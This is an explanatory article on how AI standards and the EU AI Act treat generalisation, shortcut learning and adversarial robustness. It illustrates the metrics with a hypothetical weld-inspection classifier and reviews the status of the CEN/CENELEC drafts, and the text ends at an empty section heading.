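# Generalisation, resistance to shortcut learning and adversarial robustness as requirements in AI standards

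## What the three properties mean and what a standard can require

Generalisation, resistance to shortcut learning and adversarial robustness are properties of machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A model generalises when it performs well on data that was not used to train it. It resists shortcut learning when it bases its answers on evidence that will still be present in use, rather than on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in the developer's data. It is adversarially robust when it still gives right answers after someone has altered its inputs to deceive it.

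Lawmakers have begun to require these properties but mostly leave the detail to technical standards. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, observe that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but sets no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. A laboratory cannot test a product against the sentence "the system shall be robust" unless it also knows which inputs to use, what to count, and the count at which the product fails.

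### One classifier, five error rates

A hypothetical classifier labels photographs of welds as sound or cracked. Its developer trained it on 10,000 photographs from one factory, site A, and kept another 1,000 from the same factory for testing.

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for a photograph, $y$ for its true label, and $\ell(f(x),y)$ for the loss, which is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. Let $P$ be the training distribution: the whole stream of photographs that site A, with its welds, cameras and habits, would produce. The expected error on that distribution is

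$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, since the stream has no end. The 1,000 held-back photographs give an estimate. The model gets 50 of them wrong, so the estimate is 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points for the luck of the sample. On the $n=10{,}000$ training photographs it makes only 100 mistakes, or 1%. The difference is the generalisation gap,

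$$R_P(f)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

here about 4 points. A small gap is a weak thing to ask for by itself, because a model that is wrong half the time on both sets has a gap of zero.

The developer then sells the system to a second factory, site B, whose photographs follow a different distribution, $Q$. The difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift, and the error under shift, $R_Q(f)$, is the same formula with $Q$ in place of $P$. The model gets 200 of 1,000 photographs wrong at site B. A related quantity, which can be computed without a second site, is the largest error within any subgroup $g$ of $P$, written $\max_g R_{P_g}(f)$.

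The last error rate brings in an attacker. A threat model sets out what the attacker knows, can change and can afford, and the "can change" part becomes a set $U(x)$ of permitted alterations of each photograph. Suppose the attacker may shift the brightness of every pixel by at most 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which no inspector would notice. The adversarial error is

$$R_P^{U}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in U(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

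The maximum inside the brackets means that a photograph counts as an error if even one permitted alteration makes the model's output wrong. The expected value then averages over photographs. If 900 of the 1,000 test photographs have such an alteration, the adversarial error is 90% and the robust accuracy, the share of photographs with no such alteration, is 10%. Testers search for harmful alterations and may miss some, so the true error is at least as high as the one they measure.

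| Quantity | Photographs | Wrong | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 10,000 from site A, used in training | 100 | 1% |
| Error on the training distribution | 1,000 new ones from site A | 50 | 5% |
| Error on the worst subgroup | 40 of those 1,000 | 30 | 75% |
| Error under distribution shift | 1,000 from site B | 200 | 20% |
| Adversarial error | the 1,000 new ones from site A, with alterations | 900 | 90% |

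The subgroup of 40 explains what went wrong at site B. Of the 1,000 test photographs from site A, 760 show sound welds and 240 show cracked ones. Workers there usually take cracked welds to a repair station and photograph them under a bright lamp, as they did for 200 of the 240. They photographed the other 40 in the main hall, along with the sound welds. The model labels all 200 lamp-lit cracks correctly, misses 30 of the 40 in the hall, and raises a false alarm on 20 sound welds. Site B has no repair station, so all of its 240 cracked welds are photographed in ordinary light. The model misses the same three quarters of them (180) and raises 20 false alarms, for a total of 200 mistakes. It makes more mistakes at site B because the mix of photographs is different, although it performs the same on each kind of photograph at both sites.

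For any model, the error on the worst subgroup is at least as high as the average error, and the adversarial error is at least as high as the ordinary error, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. A low ordinary error doesn't limit how high either can be. If a new site is only a new mix of subgroups already in the test data, its error cannot exceed that of the worst subgroup. This limit no longer holds if the new site uses a new camera or welds a metal that site A never welds.

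Stability does not imply quality either. A program that labels every weld as sound has an error of 24% at site A, at site B and under any attack. Its adversarial error is much lower than the trained model's, but it never finds a crack. The ISO/IEC draft for part 3 of the 24029 series on neural networks defines "stability" as the ability to produce invariant output under specified perturbations of the input. The program meets that definition perfectly, so a stability requirement needs to be paired with a correctness requirement.

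The word "robust" has a different meaning in *Robustness and Generalization* (2010), which proves that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". Weak robustness is a property of the training method rather than the finished model, and it is defined by comparing average losses on training samples and on test samples. The definition involves no attacker, so the theorem does not support the idea that a model that generalises well will withstand one.

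### Why an ordinary test cannot reveal a shortcut

The lamp at site A is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but not where the system will be used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard account, treats many apparently separate failures of neural networks as symptoms of this one problem. Its simplest demonstration uses a small network trained to classify pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its performance dropped to random guessing, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape.

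At least three rules solve the original pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). If two rules $f$ and $g$ give the same answer on every input that $P$ can produce, then $R_P(f)=R_P(g)$, and no test set drawn from $P$ can distinguish them, however large it is. Test sets are usually made by splitting one collection at random, so that training and test data are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. This carries every coincidence in the collection into the test set. Only data that differ systematically from the training data (out-of-distribution data) can distinguish the rules.

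The fault is slightly easier to find in the weld data, because site A left 40 exceptions. A developer who recorded where each photograph was taken and broke the score down by location would find the 75%. Had the workers used the repair station every time, that subgroup would be empty and no analysis of the test set could expose the fault. Collecting more photographs at site A would not help. Geirhos and colleagues stress that simply enlarging a dataset does not remove shortcut opportunities, because many of them are real regularities, such as grazing cows mostly standing on grass.

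*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) discusses shortcuts under the i.i.d. setting, as a result of samples that do not represent the population, whereas Geirhos and colleagues identify a shortcut by failure on data of a different kind. The difference affects how a requirement is drafted, because an unrepresentative sample calls for rules about data collection and a hidden cue calls for a different test. Both accounts depend on a stated operating domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work. The lamp is a good cue if the weld classifier will only ever run at site A and the workers keep their habits, but relying on it is a defect if the system is meant to work in any factory.

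Resistance to shortcuts has no error formula of its own, so a tester picks a distribution $Q$ in which the suspected cue no longer correlates with the label and compares $R_Q(f)$ with $R_P(f)$. For the welds, the tester could photograph every test piece twice, with the lamp on and off, and count how many answers change. This method requires the tester to suspect the lamp beforehand.

Geirhos and colleagues propose three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test. It should contain a clear shift, it should have a well-defined intended solution, and most current models should do poorly on it. Standards can adopt the second condition directly. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", so drafters have to write down which evidence the system ought to use. The third condition is a poor fit for standards. Researchers want a benchmark that most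 models fail, and they replace it when models catch up, but a standard that most products fail, with a test that needs replacing every year or two, would be hard to put into law.

An adversarial test does not replace a test for shortcuts, although the two problems are related. Geirhos and colleagues describe attacks as worst-case out-of-distribution tests for one particular model, and they think adversarial examples (inputs altered on purpose to cause a wrong output) are at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning. But the attack only explores the set $U(x)$. Changing each pixel by two brightness steps cannot remove a bright lamp from an image, so a weld classifier could get a perfect score on the attack test and still fail at site B.

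### What a standard is, and two kinds of requirement

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use (*standard*, 2013). The main international bodies writing AI standards are the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which work through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. This subcommittee prepared TR 24029-1, the first part of the robustness series (ISO/IEC, 2021). In Europe, two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, adopt international texts or write their own. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes all of these bodies as industry-led. Their standards are voluntary, though a law can attach advantages to following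 one.

A process requirement covers what the developer must do or document, such as "The developer shall record the origin of all training photographs and review them for misleading cues". A performance requirement sets a result that the system must reach in a defined test, such as "The model shall miss no more than 5% of cracked welds at a factory that supplied no training data".

An auditor can check the process rule by reading files, and the rule can cover things that no test does, such as how the developer will respond when the cameras change. But a developer can follow the rule faithfully and still ship a bad model. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would have been a sensible process step, but the model could still have inferred gender from the names of all-women colleges, so only measuring the tool's output would have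 revealed the bias.

Drafters of AI standards have nonetheless favoured requirements on process, and Pouget and Zuhdi give a reason. Engineers can break conventional software or an engine into parts, check each against a specification and then validate the whole. Most machine-learning systems cannot be divided this way, so engineers must judge them by intensive testing, which is a poor guide to how they will perform in new situations. Many standards therefore cover governance, transparency and human control rather than technical specifications that their drafters are unsure of. That choice is understandable, but it leaves a buyer with no evidence about the error at site B.

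### The five parts of a testable requirement

According to arc42, a software-architecture project that collects definitions of quality terms, the international quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 defines robustness as the degree to which an AI system maintains its functional correctness "under any circumstances". Tamponi and colleagues find much the same definition in TR 24029-1 and rightly object that it is too abstract to use. No image classifier can maintain its correctness when the camera lens is covered, for example. They ask instead for a statement of the "robustness of what" (which aspect of performance must stay stable) and the "robustness to what" (which changes in the input the system must withstand).

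Freiesleben and Grote had already put this more formally. On their definition a target $T$, such as accuracy in use, is robust to a modifier $M$, such as the source of the photographs, within a domain $D_M$ and with tolerance $\alpha_T$, if

$$d_T\big(T,\;T\,|\,do(M)=m\big)\le\alpha_T\quad\text{for all } m\in D_M.$$

Here $do(M)=m$ means that somebody sets the modifier to the value $m$, and $d_T$ measures how far the target moves as a result. It is a good definition, and it lacks one thing that a laboratory needs, namely instructions for finding out whether the inequality holds. ISO/IEC's *FprEN ISO 17007* (2025), a guide for people who draft documents of this sort, lists test methods separately from the requirements on the product. With that addition, a testable requirement has five parts:

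1. a property, including what must stay correct and against what;
2. a domain, meaning the conditions or the set of alterations over which the property must hold;
3. a test procedure;
4. a metric;
5. an acceptance threshold, the number that separates a pass from a fail.

Such requirements exist outside AI. Pouget and Zuhdi cite a European specification for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV or SARS-CoV-2. It sets out how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, which metrics to record and which thresholds to exceed.

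A standard that requires only "robustness" permits almost any test. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One team tested a kidney-cancer classifier with six kinds of adversarial attack. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams compared the same accuracy-type score before and after the change in test images, and both called the result robustness. The first study measured adversarial robustness and the second measured generalisation, and neither result is evidence about the other property.

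The domain cannot simply be "every input". Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that a requirement this broad rules out any useful model. For example, a standard might require a model to keep its answer whenever a realistic photograph changes by less than some fixed amount. If a picture of a sound weld can be turned gradually into a picture of a cracked one, through realistic pictures all the way, that path can be divided into steps smaller than the fixed amount. A model that labels the first picture sound must then label the next one sound, and so on up to the cracked weld. Only models that give every weld the same label can comply. The argument needs the unbroken path, which one may doubt exists for some kinds of data, but Hornischer also has a more general theorem that doesn't need it. Hornischer thinks a probabilistic notion of robustness is the promising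 alternative. The adversarial error defined above similarly tolerates some failures near the boundary, because it measures the share of inputs on which the model fails.

Somebody must also choose the set $U(x)$, and users are often unsure which alterations they care about. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) treats that uncertainty as a reason to allow some tolerance in the set. The paper's theoretical guarantee is relative, unlike a pass mark. It requires a model's adversarial error to be within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the lowest that any model in a given class achieves. If the lowest adversarial error in the class is 40%, a model with 41% can satisfy the guarantee.

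In the introduction to part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC (2023) distinguish between demonstrating by statistical analysis that a system maintains its performance and proving that it does. A statistical procedure has to fix the sample size, because a small sample makes a model that falls short of the requirement more likely to pass. If a laboratory tests 200 cracked welds and allows up to 10 misses (5%), a model whose true miss rate is 7% will still pass roughly one time in six.

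The choice of metric can hide a failure. The same 1,000 answers at site B have a mediocre error rate of 20% but a disastrous miss rate of 75% on cracked welds. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* calls the common practice of measuring robustness by ordinary accuracy under shifted conditions theoretically unjustified and proposes a different metric.

A threshold can set a minimum level of performance or limit how far performance may fall. Freiesleben and Grote's tolerance is the second kind. Used alone, it would pass the program that labels everything sound, because that program's performance never falls, so a careful drafter sets both kinds. How strict they should be depends on how much harm an error would do. Freiesleben and Grote would allow far less deviation in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters e-mails from fraudulent academic publishers. No theorem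 determines the right threshold, and Pouget and Zuhdi report that standard setters at CEN and CENELEC are reluctant to fix thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they feel they have neither the expertise nor the authority to do so.

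## The EU AI Act: a legal duty of robustness without a finished standard

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices (Annex I). Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or identifying people by their faces. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must ensure it complies with Articles 9 to 15. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no numerical threshold or test. CEN and CENELEC are supposed to supply the detail in standards. Their current project on robustness dates from August 2026, more than three years after the European Commission first requested one.

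### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Suppose the weld classifier counts as high-risk because the safety of a machine depends on it. Paragraph 1 requires it to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its lifecycle. Under Article 8, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the formal order for the AI Act's standards, explains "state of the art" as technical capability that practitioners accept as good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental.

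This ties the duty to what the industry can already do. The weld classifier has a robust accuracy of 10%. If every classifier on the market does about as badly, its provider can argue that 10% is the state of the art. An inspector who disagrees would have to argue that the intended purpose requires more, and the Act gives no figure for that either.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, so it is unclear whether this duty covers benchmarks for adversarial attacks. The paragraph does not require providers to use any resulting benchmarks.

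Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 extends this to the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and to known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. The weld classifier's provider could declare an accuracy of 95%, measured at site A. The provider would have to warn buyers about the lamp if it knew that the lamp affected performance. If it had never broken its results down by location, it would not know this, and a buyer would have to argue that the problem was foreseeable.

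Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. It lists technical redundancy as a remedy, including backup and fail-safe plans. Redundancy helps when parts break, since a second camera can take over from the first. But it does little against a shortcut, because a second classifier trained on the same photographs would probably miss the same cracks in the main hall.

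The rest of paragraph 4 deals with systems that keep learning after sale. Their developers must eliminate or reduce the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If site A retrained the weld classifier every month on photographs the classifier had labelled, each crack it had missed in the hall would enter the training data as a sound weld, reinforcing the error.

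Paragraph 5 brings in the attacker. Systems must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several named problems:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with ready-made components used in training;
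- adversarial examples or model evasion, which the Act describes as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract private information such as training data;
- model flaws.

A provider could take measures against all of these and still have a robust accuracy of 10%. Article 9 comes closest to setting a pass mark. It requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The provider therefore chooses the threshold, the test procedure, the metric and much of the domain, which are four of the five parts of a testable requirement.

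### What the data rules add

Article 15 mentions neither generalisation nor shortcuts. "Consistent" performance could be read to include performance at a new factory, and a recital (one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act) adds "unexpected situations" to the errors and faults that a system should withstand. Article 10, on data, contains more definite rules.

Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. A weld classifier sold for use in any factory but trained only on images from site A would have trouble meeting these requirements. But the provider writes the intended purpose. If the stated purpose is to classify welds photographed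 under site A's conditions, the same data become representative, and the failure at site B becomes the fault of a buyer who used the product outside its purpose. This can be an honest way to sell a limited product, provided that buyers can tell from the stated purpose whether it covers their factory.

These rules help against shortcuts that come from an unrepresentative sample, but they help less against real regularities, such as the grazing cows in Geirhos and colleagues' example, because a representative sample will also contain them. Article 10 does require providers to look for gaps in their data and for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Once someone suspects that a lamp is making a model miss cracks in a safety-critical weld, the problem arguably falls under that duty.

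The Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system before it goes on the market, but does not specify what the evaluation must be independent of. A random tenth of the photographs from site A would be independent in that they were not used to build the model. Testing on photographs from a second factory would be independent in a much stronger sense. Only the second test is external validation, which means testing on data from places that played no part in building the model. A standard could specify in one sentence which test a provider needs.

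### What the Commission ordered

Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. They can rebut this "presumption of conformity" with evidence. The presumption applies once the standard is complete and referenced in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission requests the standard, CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission checks the result before publishing the reference. Providers may ignore the standard, but then they have to argue from the text of Article 15 alone that their level of robustness is appropriate.

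The lack of a standard also affects who may assess some biometric systems. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may assess its own system. If no such standards exist, and the Commission has not issued "common specifications" as a substitute, Article 43 requires an outside body to carry out the assessment.

The Commission made its first standardisation request, M/593, in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. A second request, M/613, followed on 23 June 2025 to match the final law. CEN and CENELEC call it an amendment, although it formally repeals and replaces the first. The new request covers ten subjects. It lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately but requires the three to be kept coherent. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC had already reported significant delays, yet the new request set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after its adoption.

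The European Commission's request gives specific instructions on accuracy. Standards must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure their accuracy metrics and levels, and to validate that these are effective, with regard to the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where justified, the standards should also give metrics for particular kinds of system, measured against suitably defined levels. The Commission defines accuracy as the capability of the system to perform the task for which it was designed, and warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", the share of right answers, which is only one possible metric. This definition is useful for generalisation because a classifier designed to work in any factory does not perform its task if it cannot find cracks at site B, even if it scores well at site A.

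The standardisation request's entry on robustness is two sentences long. It requires standards to contain specifications for robustness that cover all the elements of Article 15(4). This refers the drafters back to the Act, which relies on their standard for the detail.

Some general conditions apply to all ten subjects. "Where applicable", standards must include methods for testing and objectively verifiable criteria. They may be based on technology, process or methodology, so one consisting largely of process requirements could satisfy the request. They need not consider every intended purpose, but they must at least offer a range of technical options, possibly with guidance on choosing between them. Each harmonised standard must also have an annex that maps its clauses to the Act and lists what the standard does not cover. This last condition is a good one because it prevents a standard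 on one narrow aspect of robustness from giving a presumption of conformity with the whole of Article 15(4).

### The drafting history

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which at first planned a single "AI trustworthiness framework". StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, a call for experts, lists five subjects for the framework: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), JTC 21 declined to develop its trustworthiness and risk-management standards jointly with ISO/IEC because of the specifics of the European context. The committee could have based its text on international work such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks.

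The committee then divided the framework into parts. The project page of the German standards institute DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists Part 2, "Accuracy and robustness", as prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). It gives the start date as 15 May 2025. According to the Serbian institute, ISS, a comment period on the draft ended on 6 January 2026, at a preparatory stage before the public enquiry. In March 2026 a separate draft on computer vision still referred readers to prEN 18229-2 for robustness.

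By July, Part 2 had a different subject: Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists it as "Transparency" and has no part for accuracy or robustness. Those two subjects reappeared in August as separate projects. In November 2026, DIN still listed Part 2 under its old title, above a summary of a standard on transparency, which can easily mislead anyone who looks up the number.

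| Part of EN 18229 | Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | CEN and CENELEC: draft of May 2026 sent out for enquiry |
| 2 | Transparency (earlier: accuracy and robustness) | DIN: draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | DIN: draft dated September 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | DIN: project begun 4 August 2026, no draft listed that month |
| 5 | Robustness | DIN: project begun 4 August 2026, no draft listed that month |

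The new arrangement lets work on logging, transparency and human oversight go ahead before the two subjects that need measurement are finished. It also leaves robustness outside the standards bodies' own schedule. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A project begun in August 2026 could hardly meet that date. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the project began, unless the Commission extends it.

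One AI Act standard has made it through the whole process. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, reported that the Commission had published the reference to EN 18286:2026 in the Official Journal, the first for any standard under the Act. The standard covers quality management, and providers that apply it are presumed to conform with Article 17, which requires written procedures, including for testing and validation. There is nothing improper in publishing a process standard first, but this one gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15. The weld classifier's provider could therefore have a quality system that authorities presume to be lawful and a product that misses three quarters of the cracks at site B.

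EN 18286 also gives a rough idea of how long a standard takes to be cited in the Official Journal. JTC 21 had adopted the proposal for it by September 2024, and it was cited a little over two years after the proposal. At that pace, a robustness standard begun in August 2026 would be cited in the autumn of 2028. The work may go faster, since the drafters can reuse text from the old Part 2, or slower, since robustness is harder to agree on than quality management.

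The duties for the uses listed in Annex III were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. At the pace of EN 18286, the robustness standard would miss both dates. The ETUC, in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), had expected the amending package to have no significant effect on JTC 21's work. The delay gives the committee more time, but a provider that needs a year to test and redesign a product needs the text at least a year before the duty applies.

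### The cybersecurity draft

Work on Article 15(5) is further along. In May 2026 the standards bodies sent draft prEN 18282 to their national members for enquiry. The scope clause of the draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), repeats the Act's list of attacks almost word for word. According to the clause, the draft provides objective criteria for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. The draft has no normative references, so following it does not require following any other standard, including ISO/IEC 24029.

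Its introduction sets out principles for applying it, and two of them limit what a buyer can expect. Principle 4 is that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, which is a fair description of the field. The measures therefore aim at appropriate resilience and do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Because techniques are still evolving and are not equally mature for every type of system, Principle 3 allows the provider to use alternative measures where a specific technique is not "reasonably attainable", as long as it can justify them in its technical documentation.

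Some exception of this kind is unavoidable, because a defence that works for a small image classifier may not exist for a large language model. But the exception is open to abuse, because providers assess their own conformity for most of the uses in Annex III. The company that finds a technique too difficult will often also decide whether that difficulty justifies leaving it out. If an alternative measure has to pass the same test as the technique it replaces, Principle 3 merely lets engineers choose how to pass it. Otherwise, a provider can offer a written justification instead of a test result.

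CEN and CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The draft's illustration is an artificial noise pattern that misleads an image classifier. Article 15(5) doesn't limit the size of the perturbation and covers any input designed to cause a mistake.

A welder who wants a cracked weld to get past the weld classifier can photograph it in the main hall without the lamp, and the classifier will miss the crack three times out of four. He has designed an input to cause a mistake, but the photograph contains no perturbation. It is an ordinary picture of a kind that site A produces every day. A test based on the draft's definition could leave this attack out, although it is the easiest one available and the one somebody in a factory is most likely to think of.

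A second weakness is that the definition depends on a change in behaviour, so the program that labels every weld as sound has no adversarial examples. The definition also sets no size limit for a "small" alteration and no unit for measuring it. A tester needs both to construct the set of permitted alterations, $U(x)$.

The draft separately defines model evasion more broadly, as an attack in which the attacker can alter correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of inputs. That would include the welder. Since the clause on countermeasures is headed "Adversarial attacks or model evasion", it may cover attacks that the narrower definition leaves out. It would be safer to correct the narrower definition. The Commission's request forbids standards from defining terms in ways that contradict the Act's intent, and the drafters could use the Act's own description.

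The clause on testing has the headings one would hope for. Under "Adversarial testing", subclauses cover identifying the relevant attacks, designing and executing the test, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Further subclauses cover red-team testing (in which people act as attackers and try any method they can find) and acceptance criteria. The rest of the threat model, which is what attackers can change and what resources they have, has no heading of its own, though it could come under test design.

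The page numbers in the table of contents give some indication of how detailed the draft is. Adversarial testing, with all its subclauses, takes up about one page of more than fifty. The acceptance criteria share a page with two kinds of testing and the start of the clause on documentation. That is too little space for a list of thresholds for different types of system, but ample room for a rule that providers must set and justify their own.

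### Metrics for computer vision

The draft on computer vision, prEN 18281, shows how much detail standardisers can provide when they limit themselves to measurement. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has 39 entries on evaluation methods, from plain accuracy to measures of how well a system tracks several moving objects, and matches them to tasks such as detecting objects or estimating depth. Every calculation must be reproducible. If one class is much rarer than another and this affects the metric, the user must correct for it, for instance by using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class.

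This correction partly helps with the weld classifier. At site B, the classifier's ordinary accuracy is 80%, but it finds only 25% of the cracked welds and clears 97% of the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 61%, which is a much better measure of how badly it works. At site A, its balanced accuracy is 92% and its ordinary accuracy is 95%, so a developer with data from site A alone would see nothing alarming.

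The draft states that its metrics are measurements at one point in time under defined test conditions and do not on their own guarantee stable performance across deployment contexts. It says that evaluation data "should" represent real operating conditions, which in a standard is a recommendation, as a requirement would use "shall". One of the listed metrics, the Fréchet inception distance, can give a rough measure of distribution shift by comparing a training dataset with the data a system receives in operation. It compares only the averages and spread of certain image features, so a low value does not prove that two datasets are alike in every way that matters. It also does not measure how many more mistakes the model will make.

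Unlike prEN 18282, the March 2026 draft of prEN 18281 has no annex that maps its clauses to the AI Act. The Commission's request requires harmonised standards to have one. The draft can therefore support a claim about accuracy, but it cannot by itself give a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

### Where robustness ends and cybersecurity begins

The standards bodies have divided Article 15 between Working Group 4, which handles accuracy and robustness, and Working Group 5, which wrote the cybersecurity draft. This division assumes that the subjects can be separated, but Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find the boundary unclear. They read paragraph 4 as covering unintended disruptions and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones, which roughly matches the distinction machine-learning researchers draw between non-adversarial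 and adversarial robustness. This is probably the best reading available, but one of the Act's recitals does not fit it. The recital describes technical robustness as including resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance, which is almost the wording Article 15 uses for cybersecurity.

It is also awkward to base a test on intention, because dust on a camera lens and grease that somebody has smeared on it can produce the same image, and the model makes the same mistake on both. Paragraph 5 concerns "unauthorised third parties", and the welder may not count as one, because he is an employee whose job includes taking the photographs. In that case, his trick belongs under paragraph 4, as an inconsistency that arises from interaction with people. If he does count, it belongs in the cybersecurity standard, where the definition of an adversarial example may exclude it, so both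 documents could leave his trick out.

The distinction still has some use. A provider can estimate how often a problem like dust occurs and report an average, but it has to look for the worst case when testing against an attacker, because the attacker will do the same. Drafters could therefore keep separate test procedures and require each provider to decide which one applies to each kind of altered input it identifies. Such a rule would need matching text in both standards, and only the cybersecurity standard currently has a draft out for enquiry.

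### One standard for every system, or one for each field

Article 15 applies both to a program that ranks job applicants and to one that controls a machine. Tamponi and colleagues argue that no single standard can specify how to test both for robustness, because the disturbances that matter depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They therefore propose layered standards. A horizontal standard, covering all systems, would set common principles and terms. Standards for particular fields would identify the risks and recommend tests, and providers could add new methods to a shared repository to keep the guidance current. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Commission asked for a range of technical options, which the planned standards do not yet offer.

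In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), seven researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre give their own views on what the standards should contain, and argue for a horizontal standard. They accept that a standard may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. Instead, they want it to set requirements that apply to all systems, covering how providers choose their metrics and measures and the conditions under which they must test. Requirements for particular sectors or types of system can complement these where necessary. The researchers also insist that the requirements be precise, because a document that contains only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, and a large number of abstract requirements would be counterproductive.

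Practical reasons also favour this approach. Unlike medical devices or aircraft, many uses in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, have no long-established product-safety standards. If Europe relied on sector standards alone, those fields might wait the longest for theirs. JTC 21 has had trouble finishing even one robustness standard, so a plan that requires a dozen by 2027 seems unrealistic.

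Both positions have a general layer and a specific one, but they differ over how much a provider may decide alone while only the general layer, a horizontal standard, is in force. The weld classifier's provider could then select a sensible metric, set a threshold of 90% accuracy with a reasoned justification, test on 1,000 photographs from site A and pass. The presumption of conformity would make it harder for an authority to object. Tamponi and colleagues are right to worry about this, but the problem in the example comes mostly from the choice of test data, which a horizontal standard could regulate. It could include the rule "If the intended purpose covers more than one site, the provider shall test at a site that supplied no training data." That rule makes sense for welds and X-rays, and for job applications if "site" means an employer. Thresholds do need people who know the field, because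 nobody can sensibly set one miss rate for cracked welds, tumours and good job applicants.

It is unclear whether the drafters still plan to include a method for adapting the general requirements to particular domains or applications. DIN's summary of the old Part 2 listed one. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarises the new Part 4, on accuracy, as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance "not specific to any particular sector", and mentions no method of adaptation. That summary is only two sentences long, so it may omit things that the standard will contain. If the method has been dropped, the new project has moved away from what Tamponi and colleagues recommend.

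### The Ombudsman's inquiry

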